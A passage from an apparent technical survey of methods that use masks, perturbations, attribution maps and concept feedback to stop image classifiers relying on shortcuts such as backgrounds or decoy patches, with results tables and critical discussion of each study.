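Chang and colleagues also compared fillers on Waterbirds, using a version in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background. These are the results when they removed the bird, filled the gap and trained the network not to predict the original class:

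| Filler for the removed bird | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Background painted in by a generative network | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Grey | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| Tiles of the image's own background | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Random noise | 98.1% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |

The most natural filler worked best, and the two that look most like static did worse than no editing. The ranking differed on other data. On ImageNet-9, tiling lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds to 45.9%. On photographs from new camera traps, tiling combined with a gradient penalty gave the best AUC, at 74.0% compared with 70.2% for ordinary training. The generative network, which the researchers had not adapted to such photographs, made no difference there. Ying and colleagues edited an object detector's numerical descriptions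 of image regions rather than the pixels. In their tuning runs, replacing the hidden numbers with −1 gave 70.7% accuracy, and shuffling them gave 46.1%.

Chang and colleagues advise trying all the fillers. Choosing between them requires shifted data, because a developer who went by accuracy on the usual backgrounds would pick noise or shuffling, the two worst fillers in the table.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the class. If a developer cuts a goose out of a photograph along its outline, the hole is still shaped like a goose. Chang and colleagues therefore used rectangular boxes to remove objects from the ImageNet-9 pictures, and used exact outlines only when they kept the object and changed the background. A rectangle hides the object's shape but also removes some of its surroundings. Viviano and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks on their synthetic images of crosses to keep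 some context around each one.

### Pasting objects onto real backgrounds

Another photograph can supply a natural-looking background, but swapping backgrounds freely discards any useful information in them. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, using the WILDS camera-trap photographs. The exact position of two trees doesn't help identify the species at a new camera, but a dry savanna makes some species much more likely than others. Clues like the savanna matter most when the animal is blurred or partly hidden.

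Cutting out animals with masks and pasting them onto backgrounds from other training cameras improved classification on new cameras. Ordinary training had an F1 score of 30.2%, averaged over species. Pasting onto any background raised it to 34.7%, and pasting only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5%. A species recorded by only one training camera keeps its original background, so pasting by species can't help it. In recordings of bird calls, restricting the pasting to recordings from the same region made a larger difference, scoring 37.8%, against 33.7% without the restriction.

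The species-matched pasting helped less with a stronger starting model. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions, it raised F1 on new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5%.

They also analysed a linear model in which some features of a location are useful everywhere and others are accidental. Even with unlimited photographs from each camera, ordinary training does poorly if there are fewer cameras than location features, because it can't separate the accidental features from the useful ones. Randomising all location features causes an error that adding cameras doesn't reduce. If the developer randomises only the accidental ones, the excess error shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$ for $D$ cameras. The pasting method therefore requires knowing which parts of the background to preserve, which a mask doesn't show.

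### Matching the internal activations

A classifier that recognises edited images can apply a separate rule to them. ActDiff, a method from Viviano and colleagues, makes this harder by requiring the network to represent the edited and original images in the same way. The edited image $x_{\text{masked}}$ keeps the masked region and shuffles the pixels outside it. Viviano and colleagues chose shuffling because it destroys the spatial pattern without changing the overall range of brightness. They reshuffle the pixels each time the network sees the image, so that it can't learn a fixed artefact. The loss for one image is

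$$L = L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \lVert o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $o_l$ is the list of values that layer $l$ computes, before any cut-off such as ReLU. The researchers used a layer near the end of the network. If a hospital's marker in the corner changes these values, the original and the shuffled version differ and the loss rises. The prediction loss uses the whole image, so the network still learns from images like those it will meet in use.

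As a control, Viviano and colleagues ran a simpler alternative, training only on the shuffled versions and testing on whole images. Both methods succeeded on the synthetic crosses, where the network had to ignore a box in the corner. On chest X-rays, both helped when the hospital or the viewing angle was a shortcut and lowered AUC when neither was.

ActDiff also has a loophole. If another layer follows layer $l$, the network can divide every value in layer $l$ by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten, which cuts the ActDiff term by 90% without changing the predictions. Viviano and colleagues also tried training a second network to predict from the activations whether an image was masked, while training the classifier to make those predictions fail. This method doesn't depend on scale in the same way, but it was much harder to train.

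### Counterexamples from a user's corrections

All of these methods need masks before training starts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, instead collect corrections during training with a method called CAIPI. The classifier picks an unlabelled example, usually one it is unsure about, and predicts a label. LIME then explains the prediction, and a user checks the label and the explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the example, the user marks them. For each marked part, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example with the same label but a different value for that part, then retrains the classifier with the copies included. The explanation only helps the user find mistakes, and no loss term depends on it.

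A linear classifier shows why the copies work. Suppose its score is $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$ and the user has marked $\phi_2$ as irrelevant. CAIPI adds copies with $(\phi_1, \phi_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. A classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, which have a score of exactly 1. If both copies are among them, then $w_1 + b = 1$ and $w_1 + 3w_2 + b = 1$, so $w_2$ must be zero. Copies further from the boundary have no effect.

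Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with a small decoy patch in one corner. Adding one copy of each image, with a random patch, raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three copies raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Schramowski and colleagues reported the same experiment, with training accuracies of 97% without copies and 92% with three.

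Teso and Kersting allow the marked part of each copy to take its value from another training example of the same class. This would fail for a decoy patch whose shade depends on the class, because the replacement would have the same shade as the original.

The effect of the copies also depends on the type of classifier. On the small coloured images that can be sorted by either of two rules, the copies had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which tends to spread its weight over many features, but a version that favours using few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. In all these tests, a program simulated the user and marked every irrelevant part correctly, which real users would not always do.

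### Training against changes to the irrelevant region

Adding a few copies covers only a few of the values that an irrelevant region could take. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) try to cover a whole range. Their loss adds up, over the training examples,

$$L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x + (1-M)\odot\epsilon),\, y\big).$$

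The mask determines which pixels may change, $\kappa$ sets how far each may change, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so Heo and colleagues test three approximations:

- Random noise replaces the maximum with an average over randomly chosen changes.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change. It takes seven steps that each raise the loss, and brings any pixel that leaves the allowed range back to its edge.
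- Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries intervals through the network, as Wicker and colleagues do for maps, to get limits on each class score. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

As an example of IBP, suppose the correct class scores $2c + 3s$ and the other class scores zero, where $c$ is the core feature, $s$ is the shortcut and both equal 1. The ordinary loss is 0.007. If $s$ can change by 2 in either direction, the correct class's score could fall to −1, which gives a loss of 1.3. Reducing the weight on $s$ lowers this loss, even though $s$ perfectly predicts the class in the training data. IBP's limits always include the worst case, which PGD can miss, but they become very loose in deep networks. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for networks with fewer than four layers.

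Heo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their claim that gradient penalties work only on smooth functions. They use a model with one relevant and one irrelevant input, and draw its functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Let $\rho$ measure how quickly these functions typically vary. Their first theorem gives a lower bound, proportional to $\rho$, on how much the output still changes when the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point. This bound can't hold for every dataset, since the fitted function is zero everywhere if all the labels are zero, so the theorem is better read as a description of what usually happens.

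For training against perturbations, they derive an upper bound:

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2C\rho\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest change in the irrelevant input and the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance, in the irrelevant direction, from any input to one where the loss is low. Thorough training reduces $C$, so the function can become insensitive to the irrelevant input without becoming smoother overall. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will succeed in making $C$ small.

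Perturbations work less well when the irrelevant region is large. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant pixels each predict the answer exactly, while the one relevant feature predicts it with a noise variance of $1/K$. After training with independent noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant pixels, the best linear model gives those pixels a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, this is 9% for one irrelevant pixel and 90% for 90 of them, because the independent noise averages out. If all 90 pixels changed by the same random amount, their combined weight would stay at 9%. Replacing the whole background is closer to this second case.

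### Results with perturbations and gradient penalties

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of the decoy digits, in which half of every image is a coloured decoy that reveals the digit and the two halves sometimes swap places. They also used the sugar beet leaves of Schramowski and colleagues, with the background of the test images replaced by an average colour. Their third dataset was the skin lesions with coloured patches. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. The groups are the ten digits, the two leaf classes, and the combinations of diagnosis and patch for the lesions.

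| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On the digits, the combined methods did far better than either part alone. To find out why, Heo and colleagues looked at gradients on the decoy half of the image. After training with the gradient penalty, the decoy gradients were tiny but still about a quarter as large as the digit gradients, because the penalty had reduced both. After IBP training, the decoy gradients were large in absolute terms but only a twentieth as large as the digit gradients. The two methods correct different faults, and combining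 them reduced the decoy gradients both in absolute terms and relative to the digit gradients.

On the other datasets, the combination helped less. Heo and colleagues report that the combined methods beat their parts on every dataset, but on the leaves PGD did slightly better without the penalty. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty's score varied by about 7 points between runs, so the difference between it and PGD could be due to chance. PGD with the penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. Accuracy on the worst group improved, but a clinic might not accept missing more cancers in return.

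The networks also still used the patches. When the researchers painted over the patch with its average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD training, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after IBP with the penalty. These figures varied widely between runs.

Heo and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of six ImageNet classes, using a score that rises when noise on the irrelevant region harms the classifier less than noise on the object. The score was 47.9 after ordinary training, 58.7 with PGD, and 65.0 with both PGD and the gradient penalty. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6% with both, and to 88.3% with the gradient penalty alone.

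If the range $\kappa$ is too small, the classifier can still use the shortcut. On the decoy digits, reducing $\kappa$ from 3 to 0.1 lowered the combined PGD method's worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 30.0%. Heo and colleagues could choose a good value because their validation images also had misleading decoys. On the skin lesions, training took 4.9 times as long as usual with PGD, 7 times as long with PGD and the penalty, and 3.5 times as long with IBP and the penalty.

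### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

These methods do not remove shortcuts inside the mask, and neither do penalties on maps outside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest that networks may also learn filters from patterns inside the mask, and that these filters then respond to similar patterns outside it. This could explain why their networks still used excluded regions at test time.

A shortcut can also cover the whole image. Hospitals stain tissue samples in slightly different colours, so a tumour classifier can learn to associate a colour with the diagnosis, and no mask can remove that colour while leaving the tumour visible. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues varied the stain colour at random during training. Accuracy on slides from new hospitals reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried. This approach required knowing which property was irrelevant, which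 can't be recorded in a mask.

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) extends this by generating training images in which shape, texture and background vary independently. Classifiers trained on such images of digits learned to ignore colour and texture, which were randomised in the test set. On ImageNet, the classifiers relied less on the background but still used it to some extent. The developer must still decide in advance which properties to separate.

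### Whether this is learning from explanations

Researchers disagree about whether editing the inputs counts as learning from explanations. Heo and colleagues say it does, because they use "explanation" to mean the person's specification of the irrelevant features. Gao, Gu and colleagues' survey of explanation-guided learning also includes methods that turn explanations into extra training data. In the oldest example in this literature, Zaidan and colleagues deleted highlighted phrases from film reviews and used no attribution maps. CAIPI fits Heo and colleagues' view especially well, because the user corrects an explanation of the model's own prediction.

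Ying and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish supervising a model's explanations from "supervised data augmentation", and Chang and colleagues contrast changing the model with changing the data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues use masks to cut out animals and paste them elsewhere, but call this data augmentation based on knowledge of the task and never mention explanations. On this view, a mask is just another annotation, and calling it an explanation suggests that the classifier's reasoning has become easier to read, which these losses do not require.

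The broader definition is reasonable for asking whether human rationales are useful, since both families of methods depend on them. But the distinction between the families matters when judging attribution maps, because a gain from pasting animals onto new backgrounds is evidence that the masks contain useful information, not evidence that a classifier generalises better because its map looks right.

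## Guidance without human masks

Most of the methods so far need a person to mark the evidence, which is slow and requires knowing what to exclude. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, reports that 20 annotators spent 2,500 hours just removing wrongly labelled pictures from DomainNet, a dataset of about 587,000 images. Marking evidence would be slower, since outlining an object takes longer than checking a label.

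Attribution maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, as they did with the agar behind the sugar beet leaves. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training data and found that explanations detected them poorly when the user didn't know what to look for. They worked worst for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Some maps also pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

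Several methods therefore replace the human mask with something a computer can produce, such as the network's own map or a comparison between data sources. This avoids the cost of annotation but loses the annotator's knowledge of which evidence is relevant to the task.

### Hiding the weakest evidence

The saliency guided training of Ismail and colleagues takes its mask from the network's own gradients. At each step, it ranks the pixels of an image $x$ by input gradient and replaces the $k$ lowest with random values, which gives a second image $\tilde x$. The loss is

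$$L = L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\tilde p_j}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two images get the same predicted probabilities, and 0.23 if hiding the pixels changes a prediction from 90–10 to 60–40. To keep the divergence low, the network has to respond less to the pixels it already used least, so their gradients shrink and the map looks cleaner. For text, the method replaces a low-ranked word with the previous high-ranked one, which keeps the sentence the same length.

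The procedure doubles the memory needed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one pass through the training data took about 75 seconds instead of 24.

Under distribution shift, this method can fail because the network itself determines which features are treated as irrelevant. In the earlier example with three core features, each right 80% of the time, and a shortcut right 95% of the time, the shortcut has the largest weight, so hiding the three weakest features hides all the core ones. If the classifier learned to ignore them completely, its accuracy on data where the shortcut is random would fall from 75.2% to 50%, even though its map would be perfectly clean. Real images also contain many pixels that are neither core evidence nor shortcut, so the method can still help by removing those.

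### Hiding the strongest evidence

In *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tracked a network's Grad-CAM maps during training. The maps shrank from whole objects to small details while the gap between training and test accuracy grew. Their remedy, SGDrop, hides whatever the network currently relies on most, so that the network has to use other evidence.

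SGDrop works on the activations $z$ of a convolutional layer instead of on pixels. If $\psi_c(z)$ is the score that the rest of the network gives to the correct class $c$, each activation gets the attribution

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial \psi_c(z)}{\partial z} \odot z\Big).$$

SGDrop sets the top 1% of activations to zero (250 of 25,000 in one network) and trains on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. Standard dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, sets between 20% and 70% to zero at random. Because the map changes as the network learns, SGDrop computes it from a slowly moving average of the network's past parameters, which keeps training stable.

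On ImageNet, the share of the picture with an attribution above half the maximum rose from 1% to 14%. A box drawn around that area matched the true object box (an IoU of at least 0.5) in 83% of cases, compared with 32% after ordinary training, so the maps became much more plausible. Bertoin and colleagues also report better generalisation on several image collections, but they set out to reduce overfitting, and a broader map is not necessarily safer. If a network recognises cows by their horns, hiding the horns may lead it to use the shape of the body, or the grass in the background. A strong, compact shortcut such as a coloured patch could well fall in the top 1% and be hidden, but scenery spread over thousands of activations would mostly remain.

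An earlier method of the same kind, Representation Self-Challenging, directly targets new domains. It hides the activations with the largest gradients, sometimes by image position and sometimes by channel. Schmidt ran the official code five times on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, testing on each style in turn. Average accuracy over the four styles was 83.1%, two points below the 85.1% reported in the original paper, and many of the gains in this literature are no larger than that difference.

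### Consistent maps across data sources

A developer with training data from several sources can use the differences between them as guidance. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) start by observing that maps get worse when the data shift. They scored faithfulness on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, by restoring the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance and tracking the predicted probability. The score fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones.

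Their method, DRE, takes two images $x_e$ and $x_{e'}$ with the same label but from different sources, and blends them pixel by pixel into $\tilde x = \tau x_e + (1-\tau)x_{e'}$. It then asks the map $g$ of the blend to match the blend of the two maps:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = D\big[g(\tilde x),\; \tau g(x_e) + (1-\tau)\,g(x_{e'})\big] + \gamma\big(\lVert g(x_e)\rVert_1 + \lVert g(x_{e'})\rVert_1\big),$$

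where $D$ is a distance. For a blend of 70% coyote by day and 30% coyote by night, the target is 70% of the first map plus 30% of the second. The last term favours sparse maps, because a map spread evenly over every picture would satisfy the first term.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained on all sources but one and measured accuracy on the one left out. On Terra Incognita, DRE averaged 53.0%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) with five shared classes, it averaged 79.5%, compared with 77.5%. Blending images and labels without any loss on the maps gave 47.9% on Terra Incognita and 77.4% on VLCS, so blending alone does not explain the gains. The figures for ordinary training and for blending alone come from an earlier benchmark, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the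 gap.

The researchers also tested the two terms separately, with VOC2007 as the new source. Ordinary training scored 74.6%, the consistency term alone 78.1% and both terms together 80.2%. The sparsity term alone lowered accuracy to 71.2%.

It is less clear why consistency helps. Li and colleagues argue that it makes the network rely on features the sources share, but the loss does not require this. A linear classifier has the same input gradient $w$ for every image, so the blended map and the map of the blend are both $w$, and the consistency term is zero even if the classifier uses only the background. The term does penalise maps that change irregularly between images, so the benefit may come partly from making the network smoother. The term would also fail to detect a shortcut present in every training source.

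Li and colleagues also applied the method beyond photographs, to predict how much of each patch of land is built up. They left out one region of the world at a time, and the average error fell by 18.5%.

### Learning the mask

ALIGN, the method of Hong and colleagues whose lemmas an earlier section examined, trains a second, smaller network to draw the mask. This masker outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It looks for a mask $M$ such that the classifier is confident about the right class $y$ when it sees only the masked region and unsure when it sees only the rest:

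$$L_{\text{mask}} = \big(1 - [f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M))]\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}.$$

The second term keeps the mask small, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The classifier's loss combines ordinary cross-entropy, a cross-entropy between the classifier's Grad-CAM map and the mask, and a blending term much like DRE's.

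For the first 200 steps, only the classifier trains, so that the masker has a partly trained classifier to work with. For the next 100 steps, the two alternate. The masker updates while the classifier stays fixed, then the classifier updates towards the latest masks.

The masker learns what is relevant only from the classifier and the training labels. Suppose that after the first 200 steps the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 when given only the grass and 0.6 when given only the animal. The first loss term is then $(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$ for a mask over the grass and $(1+0.3)^2 = 1.69$ for a mask over the cow. The masker therefore marks the grass, and the classifier learns to match that mask. If the classifier already relies more on the cow, the same loop reinforces the right evidence.

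Hong and colleagues compared their learned masks with those of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects in any picture without information about the task. When they blurred the background according to each mask, every classifier they tried did at least as well with the learned masks as with SAM's. The ordinary classifier's accuracy on VOC2007 was 85.9% with the learned masks and 80.0% with SAM's. But the same classifier had scored 85.4% on unblurred test photographs in the main comparison, so the learned masks mainly avoided removing useful evidence. Four volunteers also compared the masks by eye, and in the comparison that Hong and colleagues highlight, the learned masks won by only 149 to 115.

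### ALIGN on new sources

To test accuracy under shift, Hong and colleagues trained on one source and tested on each of the others, giving 12 transfers within VLCS and 12 within Terra Incognita. ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 VLCS transfers. From LabelMe to Caltech101, it reached 96.63%, compared with 90.04% for ordinary training. But from SUN09 to Caltech101, it scored 65.77%, below ordinary training at 73.37% and DRE at 83.24%.

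Averaging the accuracies over all transfers makes the differences look smaller:

| Training | VLCS average | Terra Incognita average | Transfers better than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.6% | 31.1% | – |
| Saliency guided training | 63.4% | 33.7% | 14 of 24 |
| SGDrop | 60.5% | 34.5% | 9 of 24 |
| DRE | 64.2% | 32.7% | 16 of 24 |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% | 14 of 24 |

ALIGN gained 1.3 points on VLCS and less than one point on Terra Incognita, where it was best in only one transfer and worse than ordinary training in six. Results varied widely between transfers. When trained at location 38 and tested at location 100, ALIGN scored 43.0% against 18.8% for ordinary training. When trained at location 43 instead, it scored 29.5% against 38.5%. Hong and colleagues give one figure per transfer and no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this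 is chance. DRE is also at a disadvantage here because it relies on differences between training sources, and these tests use only one source.

To isolate the value of the masks, they replaced them with SAM's outlines, with the brightness of each pixel, or with nothing. The test images came from the same sources as the training images:

| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
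| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Learned (ALIGN) | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, guidance from SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than no guidance on all four collections, and guidance from brightness did so on three. These results mostly contradict their conclusion that both kinds of guidance improve on none. Brightness helped only on VOC2007, where training the map to be bright where the picture is bright matched the learned mask to within a hundredth of a point. Such a gain is very unlikely to come from knowing where the object is.

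The row without masks is identical to the paper's DRE results, as expected, because ALIGN without masks is essentially a version of DRE. The comparison with DRE under shift can therefore replace the ablation missing from the paper. By that measure, the learned masks raised the score by 1.7 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.9 on Terra Incognita.

### Brightness as the guide

Several of the same researchers went on to use brightness as the main guide. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine it with adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Their method, EGAT, searches for a small change that raises the loss, giving an image $x^{\text{adv}}$, and penalises any difference it makes to the prediction or the Grad-CAM map $g$:

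$$L_{\text{adv}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_4 \lVert g(x) - g(x^{\text{adv}})\rVert_2.$$

A further term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, and another blends images as in DRE. Chen and colleagues argue that greyscale values bring out contrast and object boundaries. In an image of a black cat on snow, though, the greyscale copy is brightest on the snow, so the term pulls the map towards the background.

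EGAT is clearly good at resisting adversarial attacks. On LabelMe, 55.7% of its predictions survived an attack, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training. The greyscale guide has little to do with this, since the figure was also 55.7% without it, and removing it slightly or clearly improved resistance on five of the eight datasets.

When trained on one VLCS dataset and tested on another, EGAT had the highest accuracy in 4 of 12 transfers. It averaged 65.9%, against 61.5% for ordinary training, and beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12, a more consistent gain than ALIGN's. A plain penalty on the size of the input gradient, without a guide, averaged 63.6%. The results for DRE and SGDrop are not safe to compare because several of their figures are identical for a transfer and its reverse, probably through a copying error. For example, DRE has 34.75% both from Caltech101 to SUN09 and from SUN09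 to Caltech101. Chen and colleagues did not test the parts of EGAT separately under shift, so the brightness guide may have contributed nothing to the gain.

They also offer a bound on how far a prediction can move when only the background changes. If $d$ is the size of the change, $s$ the slope of the output with respect to the background at the training image, and $\kappa$ a limit on how fast that slope can vary, then

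$$|f(x_{\text{new}}) - f(x)| \le s\,d + \frac{\kappa}{2}d^2.$$

A gradient penalty reduces only the first term. Because the second term remains, such a penalty is not enough, and keeping the map steady might help. But the size of the second term depends on $d$. With a slope of zero and $\kappa = 1$, a change of 0.02 can move the output by at most 0.0002, while a change of 1 can move it by up to 0.5. Adversarial training covers only small changes, and a new background is a large one. The proof also treats the map as the input gradient, whereas EGAT trains Grad-CAM maps.

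The most informative experiment replaced the greyscale guide with human masks. Judging by the figures, it used the networks trained on Caltech101, although the caption names VOC2007. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007, so in this experiment at least, the human masks contained information that the greyscale guide lacked. The greyscale guide's 46.6% on VOC2007 was below the 48.0% from ordinary training.

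### Steering away from a shortcut detector

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses no masks, but it requires a label for the shortcut in each training image, so the developer still has to know what the shortcut is. For birds on landscapes, the label is "land" or "water", which takes far less time to add than an outline takes to draw.

The method trains two networks side by side. One, $f$, predicts the bird $y$, and the other, $h$, predicts the background $c$. A penalty keeps their Grad-CAM maps apart:

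$$L = L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y) + \lambda_c L_{\text{pred}}(h(x), c) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, S(G_f, G_h).$$

The similarity $S$ that worked best overall is the negative of the average absolute difference between the maps, each rescaled from 0 to 1. For maps with two cells, $S$ is 0 if both maps highlight the same cell and −1 if they highlight different ones. The method treats Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants, so it needs no second derivatives, but running two networks still doubles the training time.

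Because the penalty trains both networks, it can shift the background network's map instead of the bird network's. If a strip of water along the bottom edge is enough to recognise a lake, the background network's map can shrink to that strip, leaving the bird network free to use the rest of the lake. However, Medina and colleagues show example maps in which the label network concentrates on the animal.

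They compared eX2L with six established methods, including DANN and GroupDRO. DANN trains a network's internal features so that a second network cannot tell which source an image came from. GroupDRO gives most weight to whichever combination of label and shortcut has the highest loss. Besides Waterbirds, the tests included Spawrious, a set of AI-generated pictures of dog breeds in landscapes that swap between training and test. In its hard version, each breed appears in two landscapes in training and in different ones at test. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

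| Training | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.68% | 84.12% | 54.91% |
| DANN | 85.41% | 87.55% | 55.41% |
| GroupDRO | 85.95% | 90.32% | 54.40% |
| eX2L | 87.45% | 88.05% | 66.31% |

Most of eX2L's apparent 64-point improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds probably comes from how it samples the data. Ordinary training drew images at random, so few of them showed a waterbird on land, while eX2L drew equally from every combination of bird and background. In a preliminary test, Medina and colleagues tried 11 similarity measures with both kinds of sampling. Across the measures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds validation images was between 16% and 53% with random sampling and between 80% and 86% with balanced sampling.

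The eX2L experiments did not include ordinary training with balanced sampling or eX2L without its map penalty, so the exact contribution of the maps is unknown. GroupDRO is the closest control because it uses the same balanced sampling. eX2L scored 1.5 points higher than GroupDRO on Waterbirds and 2.3 points lower on the easy version of Spawrious.

The hard version is the best evidence for the map penalty. GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training there, so balanced sampling can't easily explain eX2L's 11.9-point lead. The result is still uncertain, since eX2L's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over the three runs and averaged only 38% with another of the similarity measures. With a larger network, eX2L's lead over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points.

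Keeping the two maps apart makes most sense when the object and the shortcut are in different places. On the celebrity photographs, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, both networks need to use the head region. The version of eX2L that did best elsewhere scored 82.6% on these photographs, slightly below GroupDRO's 84.1%, and a version with a more lenient similarity measure only matched GroupDRO. Yet eX2L also beat GroupDRO, 67.6% to 63.8%, on handwritten digits whose colour is the shortcut. Moving the map to another part of the digit cannot separate colour from shape, so something else must explain that gain.

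## Correcting internal concepts instead of image regions

No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, and some cues in medical images are even harder to outline. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that networks can recognise a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't find the features that reveal them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) add that demographic cues may be diffuse or may vary in location between images.

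A developer who can't outline a shortcut in an image may still be able to name it or collect examples with and without it. That is enough to correct a network's internal concepts, which are either named properties it predicts before its final answer or directions in its activations.

### Feedback on a table of concepts

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a classifier that accepts instructions such as "never use the colour grey". Its concept module divides a picture into objects and fills in a table with a row for each object and scores for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. Its reasoning module predicts the class from this table alone.

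The table's entries have names, so an explanation of the reasoning module can use them. Stammer and colleagues compute this explanation with integrated gradients, starting from a table of zeros, which gives each entry an importance score $e_j$. The user supplies a second table $A$, with 1 for entries that should matter and 0 for the rest, and the explanation loss is the average squared difference between $e_j$ and $A_j$. When the feedback only forbids certain entries, the explanation loss is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to those entries.

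They tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In the three-class version, the first class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training and validation image but has a random colour at test. The second class contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training and validation images but can also be rubber at test. The third class has no shortcut. Another version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on validation images, where the shortcuts still hold, and on test images, where they don't.

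| Training | 3 classes, validation | 3 classes, test | 7 classes, validation | 7 classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network with object masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Concept table, no feedback | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Concept table with feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

With three classes, exact masks over the relevant objects made almost no difference, because a map can highlight the cube whether the network uses its shape or its grey colour. Much of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the concept table, before anyone gave feedback. The concept module had learned from labelled objects in the original CLEVR scenes, so it had information the ordinary network never received. The fairest measure of the feedback's effect is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which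 is 9.6 points with three classes and 4.0 with seven.

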